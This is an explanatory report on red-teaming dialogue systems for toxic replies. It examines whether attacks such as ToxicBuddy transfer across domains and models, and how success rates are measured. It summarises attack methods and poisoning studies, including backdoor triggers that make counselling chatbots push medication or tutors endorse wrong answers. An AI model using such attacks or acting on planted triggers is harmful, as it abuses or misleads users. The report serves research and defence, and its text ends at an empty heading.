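# Toxic replies from dialogue systems: why attacks built for one domain may fail in another

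## What a domain, a toxic reply and a successful attack are

A dialogue system is software that converses with people in ordinary language. The term covers both the small research chatbots of around 2020 and the later assistants built on large language models. These systems learn from large amounts of human writing, some of it abusive. Researchers test them with messages designed to draw out an insult, a slur or a threat. Some of these attacks seem to work only on certain material. *Malevolence Attacks Against Pretrained Dialogue Models* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation, which is that most earlier attacks have been shown to work only on specific domains, where "domain knowledge dominates the toxic behavior of dialogue systems".

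That sentence appears in the related-work section, where Ren and colleagues contrast their method with older ones. They give no citation for it and don't test it in any experiment. They ran their attack on two collections of dialogues and reported figures for each collection, but didn't break the results down by subject. They come closest to offering evidence when they discuss ToxicBuddy, an older attack that concentrates on politics, in the same section. But they object that its political questions fit badly into an ordinary conversation and so are easy to detect, which is a different fault from failing to work.

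The claim has two parts. The first is that earlier attacks have been shown to work only on specific domains, which may be true only because nobody tried them elsewhere. The second is that domain knowledge dominates, meaning that what a system has absorbed about a domain does more to cause abuse than any other factor, such as the wording of the message or the earlier turns of the conversation. Testing the second part requires firmer definitions than the paper gives, starting with "domain".

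### Three meanings of "domain"

Researchers in natural language processing have used the word "domain" for decades without agreeing on what it covers. *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (2016) calls the term "overloaded". *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how language models cope with unfamiliar data, gives no precise definition, and its examples include telephone calls, government documents, biomedical papers and African-American English.

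Three meanings of "domain" matter for toxic replies. A domain can be a subject, as when an attack built from political messages is used in a conversation about films. It can also be a community. People discuss politics on both 4chan's /pol/ board and Reddit's r/politics section, but these are separate communities, and /pol/ is notorious for its toxicity. Or a domain can be a professional field, such as medicine, with its own vocabulary and expert knowledge.

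A study's test material determines which of these it is about. In *Why So Toxic?*, the paper that introduced ToxicBuddy, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) fed chatbots messages from both /pol/ and r/politics. Comparing those two changes the community but keeps the subject roughly constant. Comparing /pol/ with Reddit's film forum changes both, so a difference in the results could not be attributed to subject alone. *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) similarly splits domain for translation systems into provenance (where a text comes from), topic and genre, and cautions that provenance may be useless for adapting a system unless it corresponds to topic or genre.

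People find domains hard to recognise even with a definition. Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, hired twelve annotators to label about 9,100 sentences by genre (11 kinds of source, such as interviews and textbooks) and by topic, with three people labelling each sentence. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement on genre was 0.53 for single sentences and 0.66 for five-sentence passages. Agreement on ten broad topics was about 0.52 for both, and the most frequent topic label for single sentences was "no topic".

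Chat messages are short, and Si and colleagues kept only messages of 5 to 20 words. Many messages of that length probably have no recognisable subject, so an attack message that works "across domains" may not belong to any domain.

A change of domain can also alter *p(x)*, the mix of inputs, or *p(y|x)*, the relation between an input *x* and its correct label *y*. The 2022 review calls it covariate shift when only *p(x)* changes and label shift when *p(y|x)* changes. Its example of label shift is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. Toxicity has the same problem, since an insult that passes for banter among the regulars of one forum could be plain abuse in a bank's help window. So when a study finds fewer toxic replies in a new domain, either the system behaved differently or the standard for toxicity changed.

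### The systems under attack

Si and colleagues follow the traditional division of dialogue systems into task-oriented systems and open-domain chatbots. Task-oriented systems help a user complete a specific task, such as booking a restaurant or making a purchase. Open-domain chatbots talk about anything ("domain" here means subject). *Dialogue Systems Engineering* (2025), a survey of how to build and run such software, still uses this division. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) counts customer service, travel planning and technical support among the task-oriented uses.

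The distinction has become less clear, though. Early service chatbots used separate components to interpret the request, manage the dialogue and word the answer. *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (2025) traces the move from those pipelines to single large language models that do all three. A booking assistant may therefore use the same general model as a chat companion, with the same potential for abuse once the user strays from the task. Si and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly 80% of interactions in online shopping settings are chit-chat.

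A second difference, between generations of chatbots, matters more for interpreting the evidence. In much of the older work on toxic replies, researchers attacked open-domain chatbots from 2019 to 2022, such as DialoGPT and BlenderBot. Those that Si and colleagues tested had about 90 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Their developers trained them on large amounts of online conversation and fine-tuned several (trained them further on a smaller, chosen dataset) to be engaging to talk to. These chatbots had little safety training, which teaches a model to refuse or redirect harmful requests.

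*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways developers make current assistants safer: filtering training text with safety classifiers, adding safety examples in the later stages of training, explicitly training the model to refuse, and putting guardrails in the software around it. An attack on DialoGPT only had to make an abusive reply likely, while an attack on a current assistant must also overcome the training that makes a refusal likely. A prompt that does this is called a jailbreak. Because the attacks from the two periods differ in difficulty, their success rates are not directly comparable, and the older rates are best treated as historical results.

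### Toxic replies, harmful content and victim models

A toxic reply is one that is abusive, hateful or threatening. Si and colleagues similarly define toxic speech as offensive language that involves hate or violent content. Ren and colleagues use a somewhat broader category, "malevolent" responses, which may contain offensive or objectionable content. In this report, "harmful content" is a separate category that covers dangerous instructions, such as working malware. A reply can give such instructions politely, or be insulting without containing any.

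A single success rate that combines different kinds of unwanted output can hide which kinds an attack elicits. Padmakumar and colleagues point out that an attack generator trained against a general content-safety model might elicit only profanity, even though the safety model can detect many other kinds.

Most studies use a toxicity classifier, a model that scores how toxic a text is, to decide whether a reply is toxic. Si and colleagues used Google's Perspective API, which gives scores from 0 to 1, and counted a text as toxic if it scored 0.5 or more. They scored the user's message as well as the reply, because a toxic reply is more troubling when the message was innocuous. Their non-toxic-to-toxic rate is the share of *all* message-reply pairs in which a non-toxic message gets a toxic reply. If 300 of 1,000 messages are toxic, and 50 of the other 700 get toxic replies, the rate is 5%, although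 about 7% of the non-toxic messages got toxic replies.

The system under attack is called the victim model, a term from older research on adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes these examples as inputs that an attacker designs to make a model make a mistake. It also distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker can inspect the model's parameters, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs.

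### Counting successes

*PersonaTeaming* (2026), a study of automated attacks, defines the attack success rate as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. "Successful" always means successful according to a stated scorer.

An attack's success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that many published rates are the share of harmful requests for which at least one of several tries worked. A request with a 1% chance of success per try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. Their example uses 392 tries because, in one published comparison, the researchers sampled their own method that many times per request and a rival method only once.

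Duplicate messages also inflate the rate. Suppose an attacker sends 100 messages and 40 of them get toxic replies, so the attack success rate is 40%. If 31 of those 40 messages are identical and the other nine all differ, there are only ten distinct successes. The distinct attack success rate counts each of these once but keeps all 100 messages in the denominator, which gives 10%.

Ren and colleagues introduced the distinct rate, which reverses a ranking in their results. On their labelled dialogues, ToxicBuddy had a higher raw rate than their own attack (42.52% against 29.38%) but a lower distinct rate (12.53% against 28.43%). The raw rate is still informative about an attacker who wants one insult and is willing to repeat himself. The distinct rate is a better guide for questions about domains, because 31 copies of a sentence provide evidence about only that sentence.

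This correction misses near-duplicates, and an attacker model can produce more of them as it improves. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker to elicit harmful content, rewarding only success. He then measured how far apart its attacks on the same target behaviour lay in an embedding space, which places texts of similar meaning close together. In three runs, this spread fell to between 0.61 and 0.63 of its starting value, while the success rate against a fixed defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. The experiment was small, with only three runs and 26 test behaviours, and Tava chose the stopping point after seeing interim results. But the results are consistent with the claim in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that earlier automated methods typically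 achieved variety or effectiveness, but rarely both. An attacker that has narrowed in this way could achieve a high success rate by exploiting one weakness on one subject.

### What "generalise" can mean

A domain-specific attack is built from, or has been shown to work on, material from a single domain. A domain-general attack is meant to work in any subject, community or field. Whether an attack is general depends on what is carried over to the new setting. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish an attack instance, which turns a particular request into a particular attack message, from an attack method, the process that constructs such instances using a system, a set of prompts and a judge. A trained generator falls between the two, so the instance, the generator or the method could generalise.

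In the strictest sense, an attack transfers if the same *messages* work in another domain. An attacker copies a list of sentences that drew toxic replies in one domain, sends them unchanged in the other, and gets toxic replies there too.

Or the same trained *generator* might work elsewhere, writing fresh messages for the new setting without further training. Padmakumar and colleagues tested something close to this. They trained a generator on one set of attack goals and found that it also beat its untrained starting point on goals they had held back. (They call those goals "out of domain", which refers to the kind of unwanted behaviour and is a further sense of the word.)

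Alternatively, only the *procedure* might carry over, meaning that someone could gather new data and train a new generator that also works. An attack can be domain-general in this sense even if none of the generators it produces work outside their own domains.

Ren and colleagues do not say which sense they mean. Their comparison fits the third, since they fine-tuned ToxicBuddy on their labelled dialogues before testing it, to make the comparison fair. Its raw rate of 42.52% therefore shows that the procedure can work on new data. It does not show whether the original generator, trained on political messages, would have worked on those dialogues.

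### Domain or model?

Once it is clear what travels, two features of the destination can change: the domain and the victim model. That gives four cells.

| | Same victim model | New victim model |
|---|---|---|
| **Same domain** | Starting rate | Transfer across models |
| **New domain** | Transfer across domains | Both changes at once |

Suppose an attack succeeds 40% of the time in the top-left cell and 10% in the bottom-right. It is tempting to conclude that the attack was domain-specific. But if the bottom-left cell, with a new domain and the old model, stands at 36%, the change of domain cost 4 points and the change of model the other 26. If that cell stands at 12%, the domain cost 28 points and the model 2. Write *S(d, m)* for the success rate in domain *d* on model *m*, with 0 for old and 1 for new:

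*S(0,0) − S(1,1) = [S(0,0) − S(1,0)] + [S(1,0) − S(1,1)]*

The first bracket is the loss from the domain with the model held fixed. Nobody can compute it without *S(1,0)*, the bottom-left cell.

Changing the model alone can greatly reduce an attack's success rate. ToxicBuddy's non-toxic-to-toxic rate fell from 23.47% on the chatbot that had supplied its training data to between 3.27% and 8.27% on three unfamiliar ones. Si and colleagues called this an "open-world" test, but the same politics-trained generator produced the messages throughout. The distinct success rate of Ren and colleagues' attack roughly halved, from 28.43% on DialoGPT to about 14.5% on two larger chatbots, with the same dialogues. If either team had also switched to a new subject, the drop could easily have been attributed to the subject instead of the model.

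The scorer must also stay the same across domains, and so must its pattern of errors. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a scorer that errs differently on two equally safe systems can make one look safer than the other, and the same applies to two domains. Each cell also needs a baseline, the rate of toxic replies to ordinary messages in that cell, because some material draws toxic replies without any attack.

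Even with all four cells filled, the loss from a change of domain may differ from model to model, so that *S(0,0) − S(1,0)* is not equal to *S(0,1) − S(1,1)*. If Ren and colleagues are right about domain knowledge, we should expect this, because models with different training data have learned different things about each domain.

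## How training data ties toxic replies to subjects and communities

Before they built ToxicBuddy, Si and colleagues sent ordinary messages from several online communities to two chatbots and counted the toxic replies. Their figures allow a rough comparison between the effects of a message's subject and the community it came from, although they weren't testing the claim about domain knowledge, which was made three years later.

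The messages came from /pol/, 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, and from four Reddit communities (subreddits). Si and colleagues picked r/politics and r/worldnews because their subjects are close to that of /pol/, and r/movies and r/funny because both are among Reddit's ten most popular communities. They sampled a million messages from each dataset and sent each message with no earlier conversation.

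The two victim models are BlenderBot-small, which has about 90 million parameters, and TwitterBot, which has more than 700 million. Their developers pretrained both on the same archive of Reddit comments. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns from a broad mass of text. The developers then fine-tuned BlenderBot-small on conversations meant to teach it to listen and engage, and TwitterBot on Twitter posts. None of this material came from 4chan.

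To check the Perspective API's scores, three of the researchers labelled 950 messages and replies by hand, and their labels agreed with the API's about 93% of the time.

### Subject against community

The share of non-toxic messages that drew a toxic reply is a fairer way to compare these sources than the non-toxic-to-toxic rate, whose denominator also includes toxic messages. For BlenderBot-small and /pol/, 5.21% of all pairs were a non-toxic message with a toxic reply, and 66.64% were a non-toxic message with a non-toxic one. Non-toxic messages therefore made up 71.85% of the total, and 5.21 / 71.85 = 7.3% of them drew a toxic reply. The same calculation for every source gives the following results.

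| Source of messages | Average toxicity score of messages | BlenderBot-small, share of all pairs | BlenderBot-small, share of non-toxic messages | TwitterBot, share of all pairs | TwitterBot, share of non-toxic messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan /pol/ | 0.346 | 5.21% | 7.3% | 2.68% | 3.7% |
| r/politics | 0.243 | 0.97% | 1.2% | 1.46% | 1.7% |
| r/worldnews | 0.252 | 0.68% | 0.8% | 1.20% | 1.4% |
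| r/funny | 0.262 | 0.52% | 0.6% | 1.03% | 1.3% |
| r/movies | 0.214 | 0.45% | 0.5% | 0.84% | 1.0% |

Going from r/movies to r/politics changes the subject but not the platform, and the rate of toxic replies rises by a factor of 2.2 for BlenderBot-small and 1.8 for TwitterBot. Going from r/politics to /pol/ mainly changes the community, and the rate rises by a factor of 6.3 for BlenderBot-small and 2.1 for TwitterBot. So community made much more difference than subject for BlenderBot-small, but only slightly more for TwitterBot.

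Subject does seem to have some effect. Messages from r/funny had a higher average toxicity score than messages from r/politics, yet they drew fewer toxic replies from both chatbots, so the toxicity of the messages can't fully explain why r/politics drew more.

The size of the community effect also depends on the victim model. TwitterBot gave toxic replies to non-toxic messages from all four subreddits more often than BlenderBot-small did, but only about half as often to those from /pol/. The two models had the same pretraining data, so the reversal presumably comes from their fine-tuning or size. Si and colleagues suggest that TwitterBot's Twitter data may have contained offensive material, which could explain its higher rates on Reddit messages but not its lower rate on /pol/.

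The comparison between /pol/ and r/politics is seriously confounded because "non-toxic" covers every score from 0 to just under 0.5, so a sneering message at 0.45 counts the same as a polite one at 0.05. Since /pol/ messages score higher on average, those below the threshold are probably more hostile too, and hostility alone could draw more toxic replies. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a large language model of that name, found that when the model continued a text, the toxicity of the continuation closely followed the toxicity of the opening.

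Si and colleagues sorted the non-toxic /pol/ messages that had drawn toxic replies from BlenderBot-small into 100 clusters by meaning, and found that clusters with milder messages tended to have harsher replies. This looks like the opposite result, but it doesn't show how often mild messages draw toxic replies, because the analysis included only messages that had already drawn one.

The results for openly toxic messages hint that hidden hostility matters. BlenderBot-small replied toxically to 11.3% of these messages from /pol/ and 6.5% from r/politics, while TwitterBot did so for 15.3% and 13.1%. The /pol/ rate is 1.7 times the r/politics rate for BlenderBot-small and 1.2 times for TwitterBot, a much smaller gap than among non-toxic messages, so a message's origin matters less once it is plainly abusive. Separating the effect of hostility from that of community would require comparing messages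 with equal toxicity scores from the two sources, but the published rates only split messages at a score of 0.5.

/pol/ and r/politics don't really share a subject either. The /pol/ messages that drew toxic replies were often about race and gender as well as politicians. The two communities also use different slang, and the scorer may rate a reply as more toxic merely because it names an ethnic group. The factors of 6.3 and 2.1 are best read as the combined effect of all the differences between the two forums.

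### Toxic replies without a sensitive subject

Some bland messages also drew toxic replies, so subject isn't the only factor. One cluster contained generic questions with very low toxicity scores. One of these, which asked what some people had been talking about, scored 0.05, and BlenderBot-small answered it with a personal insult that scored 0.68.

Si and colleagues think unusual words may cause some of these cases. A stock question, such as one asking what somebody meant by a remark, could be completed with any name or term, and a rare one may make the chatbot produce almost random words, some of them abusive. They didn't test this explanation.

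They also noticed that many of the successful messages were questions. The most common three-word sequences looked like the beginnings of questions, and a count of the messages' final characters also suggested this. But they counted questions only among the successful messages, so the evidence doesn't show that questions succeeded more often than other messages. If half of the successful messages were questions, questions would be overrepresented if they made up a tenth of all /pol/ messages, but not if they made up half. Their list of common subject words has the same problem, since "trump" would be frequent in almost any sample from a political board. Their later work on ToxicBuddy gives better evidence that form matters. Making the generated messages start with common three-word openings raised its success rate, although some of those openings also named a political subject.

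So the wording of a message may matter, as well as its subject and its community. All three effects could come from how these chatbots learn.

### How next-word training links a cue to abuse

A chatbot of this kind learns from pairs of a context *c* (the last few turns of a conversation) and the reply *r* that a person actually gave. Training adjusts the model to make each word of the real reply as probable as possible, given the context and the words before it. Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, write the quantity to maximise for each pair as

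*L* = Σₜ log *p*(*r*ₜ | *c*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₜ₋₁)

where *r*ₜ is the word (strictly, the token, which may be part of a word) at position *t*.

Suppose that messages containing a certain cue get an abusive reply a fraction *q* of the time in the training data, and that the model gives abusive replies a total probability *p* after that cue. Treating replies as simply abusive or not, the average log-probability is

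*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

which is highest when *p* = *q*. If people answered messages about one politician abusively 4% of the time and messages about gardening 0.1% of the time, a model that fits the data perfectly will reproduce both figures. Nobody has to label anything as toxic, or intend the model to learn the difference.

The context in this formula is only a string of words. A politician's name, a piece of forum slang and the opening words of a sarcastic question are all potential cues, and a model learns to use whichever of them help predict the reply, so subject, community and form can all matter at once. This also explains how /pol/ could draw the most abuse from chatbots that had never been trained on it. No training set contains every possible message, so a model has to treat a new message like similar ones from training, and /pol/ messages may resemble the Reddit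 arguments in which people insulted each other.

"Domain knowledge" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the cause. The chatbots' high rate on /pol/ can't come from having learned how people on /pol/ talk to one another. They could have learned elsewhere that certain kinds of message tend to get certain kinds of answer.

How a dialogue system chooses its words complicates the link between its training data and its replies. Si and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial replies at each step and returns the best complete one. An abusive reply with a 4% probability therefore appears only when it outranks the alternatives for a given message, not 4% of the time. A single unusual word in the message may be enough to make that happen.

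### Varying the pretraining data

In these ways, training data could produce the pattern that Si and colleagues found. To show that it does, researchers have to change the data and retrain the model, which is expensive. For some years they mostly examined existing datasets instead.

The best-known early work is *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a collection of 100,000 text openings for measuring how often a language model continues a passage toxically. Researchers still use it. *GAPS* (2026), a paper on reducing toxicity by adjusting a model's internal signals, sampled ten continuations of each prompt and counted the toxic ones, which it describes as common practice. The 2020 work also looked for the source of the toxicity in two large collections of web text, one of them GPT-2's pretraining data. The other was OpenWebText, an open collection of articles that Reddit users had shared and voted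 up. The Allen Institute for AI's project page puts its toxic share at 2.1%. Some of those articles had circulated on subreddits that Reddit later banned or quarantined. Anyone training on this collection was partly relying on the taste of particular communities, but its contents alone can't show which documents caused which replies.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. Each version's training data combined a fixed amount of filtered web text with a different amount of 4chan posts, from 0% to 25% of the total. The posts came from the same /pol/ dataset that Si and colleagues had used for their messages. Li, Chen and colleagues trained each version twice from different random starting points, then scored its output from 0 to 100 with the Perspective API.

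More 4chan data made the untreated model more toxic, at least up to a share of 20%. When 4chan data made up 10% of the training text, the model's score on the RealToxicityPrompts openings rose from 31.15 to 46.08, and its score on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about 13 demographic groups, rose from 41.40 to 49.50. The rest of the training text stayed the same, so this is good evidence that toxic training data causes toxic output.

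The experiment is weaker evidence that toxicity stays tied to a domain. Neither test set comes from /pol/, so what the model learned from that board carried over to other material. Li and colleagues did not break the scores down by subject, and their 4chan posts introduced politics, slang and abuse together. Training a version on equally abusive posts about films, or on polite posts about politics, would have helped to separate their effects.

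Their more surprising result came when they tried to make the models less toxic. They tested a prompt asking for respectful output, steering (shifting the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes) and direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. On the RealToxicityPrompts openings, the scores were:

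| Treatment after pretraining | Filtered web text only | With 10% 4chan data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.15 | 46.08 |
| Prompt for respectful output | 31.00 | 24.84 |
| Weak steering | 24.83 | 20.09 |
| Strong steering | 13.33 | 7.11 |
| DPO | 29.67 | 13.02 |

Under every treatment in the table, the model trained on 4chan data ended up less toxic. To explain this, Li and colleagues argue that when toxicity is rare in training data, its internal representation overlaps with those of unrelated concepts and is hard to change without side effects, while more examples make it more distinct. Consistent with this, simple classifiers identified toxic text more accurately from the internal activations of the model trained on 25% 4chan data than from those of the model trained on none.

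Strong steering made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, and it affected the other model less. Under weak steering, the two models predicted text about equally well, and the 4chan model was still less toxic. The benefit peaked at a share of 10% and then shrank.

Li and colleagues also tested the models with 200 harmful requests, using a white-box attack. Without steering, the attack succeeded about equally often on the model trained on filtered text (80%) and the one trained with 4chan data (82%). With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%, respectively.

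Extensive exposure to a toxic community thus made the raw model worse but the treated model better. If that holds for larger systems, knowing where a current assistant's pretraining data was most abusive is not enough to predict its weak subjects. One billion-parameter model is limited evidence for that conclusion, but the result does count against the idea that domain knowledge always has the same effect.

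Most developers do the opposite and remove toxic text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested this with small models and a small corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful, and it included a control that Li and colleagues' study lacks. Removing those sentences before training significantly reduced stereotype bias in the model. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences hurt performance about as much but did not reduce bias to the same extent, so the effect came from removing toxicity and not from shrinking the corpus.

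In another version, the researchers had a large language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely while preserving their meaning. Bias fell only a little. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to removing only the abuse and keeping what was said, and it suggests that the polite versions may still have carried much of the association. The researchers offer another explanation, that the rewriting model added its own biases. They measured stereotypes, not toxic replies, so the result may not carry over to abuse.

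Filtering training data can remove knowledge of one subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from pretraining data by deleting individual tokens. In their largest models, this slowed learning about medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing power, and harmed other abilities less than deleting whole documents did. They also found that developers could still train the filtered models to behave as intended in medicine. Developers can evidently shape a model's behaviour in a domain it knows little about, which counts against any simple view that knowledge of a domain determines behaviour in it. The study did not measure toxicity.

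Outsiders can't do this kind of analysis for most commercial systems because they don't know what the developers removed from the training data. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models. The reports for ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention filtering harmful text, and many others described it only vaguely.

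The choice of filter also affects how much text about each group is removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven filters to samples of web pages and counted how many mentions of named people each removed. A list of banned words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men, while the Perspective API removed 0.13% and 0.11%. Two developers could therefore both claim to have filtered out toxic text, yet their models could learn quite different associations with the same groups.

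### Tampering with training dialogues

Poisoning experiments allow finer control, because the researchers decide exactly which messages in the training data get a bad answer. Poisoning is a practical danger for chatbots that keep learning from their users. Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay after it began posting racist comments it had learned from users.

Weeks and colleagues simulated such a system. Automated agents posing as users added toxic remarks to a share of a chatbot's conversations, and the researchers then trained the chatbot further on those conversations. They tested a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot and a smaller chatbot of their own, built on the language model BART. Before any tampering, both gave toxic replies less than 1% of the time, even to toxic messages.

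When 1% of conversations contained toxic remarks, the BART chatbot replied toxically to 10% to 14% of toxic messages, depending on how the agents produced their remarks, but to at most 0.12% of clean ones. When 30% did, the highest rates were 60.5% for toxic messages and 22% for clean ones. BlenderBot showed the same pattern at lower rates, reaching 43.2% and 7.6%. Weeks and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on empathetic conversations made BlenderBot more resistant, though it is also a larger model.

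A hostile message therefore seems to become a cue for abuse long before a friendly one does, which fits the idea that hidden hostility explains part of the /pol/ effect. This comparison is also confounded, because the toxic test messages came from Reddit and the clean ones from a different dataset of friendly conversations. The most elaborate of the three attacks also used abuse learned from Reddit, so some of the effect could come from the shared source. But an attack that used random toxic tweets caused just as large a jump at the 1% level, so overlap with Reddit can't be the only reason.

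Toxic remarks had a much larger effect when they suited the conversation. At the 30% level, random toxic tweets led the BART chatbot to reply toxically to only 1.5% of clean messages, compared with 22% for remarks written to suit the conversation. The attacks differed in other ways too, but this gap is what one would expect if the chatbot were learning which replies go with which contexts.

Weeks and colleagues also tied toxic replies to a single chosen word. In this backdoor attack, the chatbot is meant to behave normally until the word, called the trigger, appears. With 30% of conversations poisoned, the BART chatbot replied toxically to 89.6% of otherwise clean messages containing the trigger and to 3.3% of those without it. Under the same attack, BlenderBot replied toxically to only 2.2% of messages with the trigger, but this rose to 99.5% when the toxic remarks were more repetitive.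 Training data can evidently tie toxic replies to a word unrelated to any sensitive subject.

The results are limited because chatbots played both the benign users and the attackers. The toxicity classifier also detected only about two thirds of toxic texts, so the true rates may be higher. A filter on the training data cut the BART chatbot's toxic replies to toxic messages from 60.5% to 5.9%, but the rate rose to 36.7% when the attackers disguised their wording. When Weeks and colleagues trained a filter only on insults, the share of toxic remarks it detected in the BART chatbot's data fell from about 97% to 70%.

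In *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026) poisoned more recent models and then repeated the attack in a second professional field. They aimed for harmful guidance, not abuse. In psychological counselling, a trigger phrase made the model steer users towards medication. They tested two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, each on two collections of counselling dialogues. The simplest attack, which sought an immediate recommendation of a named antidepressant, succeeded in 82% to 92% of cases with 500 poisoned dialogues. The altered replies made up less than 0.6% of the dialogue turns, and the behaviour almost never appeared without the trigger.

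Two filters that used word rules to detect unsafe text removed none of these polite poisoned dialogues, and a safety model removed at most 0.6%.

Xia and colleagues' second field was maths tutoring, where they aimed to make the poisoned model support a student's wrong solution. An attack on the first reply and another spread over three turns each succeeded on 98.68% of 76 problems, and an attack on five open-ended turns succeeded in 59.21% of replies. The first two figures are higher than those attacks' best results in counselling, but the poisoned share of turns was also about four and a half times as large, so the comparison isn't fair. Xia and colleagues reused their procedure but trained on new poisoned dialogues built for tutoring, so the figures do not show that a model poisoned in one field would misbehave in the other.

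Xia and colleagues also checked how much of the open-ended results came from poisoning by giving the same conversation histories to unpoisoned versions of the models. In counselling, one poisoned model steered the user towards professional help or treatment in 87.06% of its replies. Its unpoisoned version did so in 59.65%, probably because treatment had already come up earlier in the conversation. Poisoning therefore accounted for about 27 percentage points in this model and fewer than 8 in the other model on the same dialogues.

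## Why an attack generator trained on one domain loses force elsewhere

Si and colleagues identified ordinary messages that drew toxic replies, then used them to train ToxicBuddy, a model that writes similar messages. Ren and colleagues criticise this attack for concentrating on politics. All of its original training messages came from /pol/, so it should be at least as likely as any other attack to fail outside its own domain.

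### Building and testing ToxicBuddy

Si and colleagues took the /pol/ messages they had sent to BlenderBot-small and TwitterBot and collected, for each chatbot, the non-toxic ones that had drawn a toxic reply. These made up 5.21% and 2.68% of a million messages, so the two collections should hold about 52,000 and 27,000. They left out the Reddit messages, which had drawn toxic replies less often.

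Next, they fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on each collection. They used the version with 124 million parameters. Each copy learned to imitate the collected messages by predicting the next word. The training data didn't include how toxic each reply had been or which feature of a message had caused it. The models therefore copied slang, politicians' names and sentence structure whether or not these had helped provoke the toxic replies.

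Finally, they sampled 3,000 new messages from the fine-tuned generator. They used nucleus sampling, which picks each word at random from the most probable candidates, here those that together account for 90% of the probability. The Perspective API rated only 4.6% of the messages from the BlenderBot-small generator and 7.7% of those from the TwitterBot generator as toxic.

Each generator then attacked the chatbot it had learned from. On TwitterBot, the non-toxic-to-toxic rate was 23.47%, almost nine times the rate for real /pol/ messages. On BlenderBot-small it was 2.70%, about half the rate for real messages, so the attack lost force even though neither the domain nor the chatbot had changed. Si and colleagues suggest that BlenderBot-small is so sensitive to its input that any small change in a message can make the attack fail. If so, its toxic replies depended more on the exact wording of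 particular messages than on their political subject.

They also sent the TwitterBot generator's messages to three chatbots that had not been used to train it. For comparison, they used a dataset of messages that people had written to lure chatbots into unsafe replies.

| Victim model | Non-toxic-to-toxic rate, ToxicBuddy | Non-toxic-to-toxic rate, human-written | Average reply toxicity, ToxicBuddy | Average reply toxicity, human-written |
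|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot-medium | 3.27% | 2.01% | 0.142 | 0.152 |
| BlenderBot-large | 6.67% | 3.50% | 0.180 | 0.206 |
| DialoGPT | 8.27% | 1.69% | 0.182 | 0.135 |

ToxicBuddy has a higher success rate than the human-written messages on all three chatbots, but this measure gives it an advantage. A toxic message can't count as a success, and the human-written messages were more toxic on average (0.423 against 0.223), so more of them were probably ineligible. On the two BlenderBots, the human-written messages drew replies that were slightly more toxic on average, but a second safety classifier flagged more of the replies to ToxicBuddy on all three chatbots. ToxicBuddy is clearly better at provoking abuse with innocuous messages, which was its purpose, but it may not provoke more abuse overall.

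Every chatbot received the same political messages, so the drop from 23.47% came from changing the model. It doesn't show whether those messages would have failed in another domain.

### The retest on other dialogues

Ren and colleagues came closer to changing the domain when they used ToxicBuddy as a baseline for their own attack. But they first fine-tuned it on their own dialogues and never tried the politics-trained version, so their retest is better evidence of how the generator behaves than of whether its messages transfer.

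ToxicBuddy's main problem was repetition. About 70% of its successes against DialoGPT were repeats, so its rate fell from 42.52% raw to 12.53% distinct. On a second collection of dialogues, from Twitter, the rate fell from 43.59% to 11.31%. The dialogues' original messages, with no attack, had distinct rates of 9.18% and 8.58%, so ToxicBuddy gained only about 3 percentage points over them once repeats were removed.

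Much of this repetition may come from Ren and colleagues' use of greedy decoding in these tests. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next word, so a generator given the same starting text writes the same message every time. Si and colleagues had sampled their messages to get variety. When Ren and colleagues switched to sampling and allowed 18 attempts, ToxicBuddy's raw rate was 81.07% and its distinct rate 78.25%, a gap of less than 3 points. The extra attempts raise both rates, so these figures aren't comparable with the single-attempt ones, but they suggest the 70% loss isn't a fixed property of ToxicBuddy.

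The rates also depend on the scorer. Human raters who judged a sample of the single-attempt results put the raw rate at 46.4% and the distinct rate at 22.8%. Repeats still account for about half of these successes, but the distinct rate is nearly twice the rate from automatic scoring.

The 42.52% is also not comparable with the 8.27% that Si and colleagues reported for the same victim, because Ren and colleagues used a different classifier and counted successes from toxic messages as well. The fine-tuned ToxicBuddy seems to have written many toxic messages, since its messages scored 0.37 higher for malevolence, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the messages they replaced. Si and colleagues had designed ToxicBuddy to provoke abuse with polite questions, so the fine-tuned version was not really the same attack.

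### Narrow material and the wrong vocabulary

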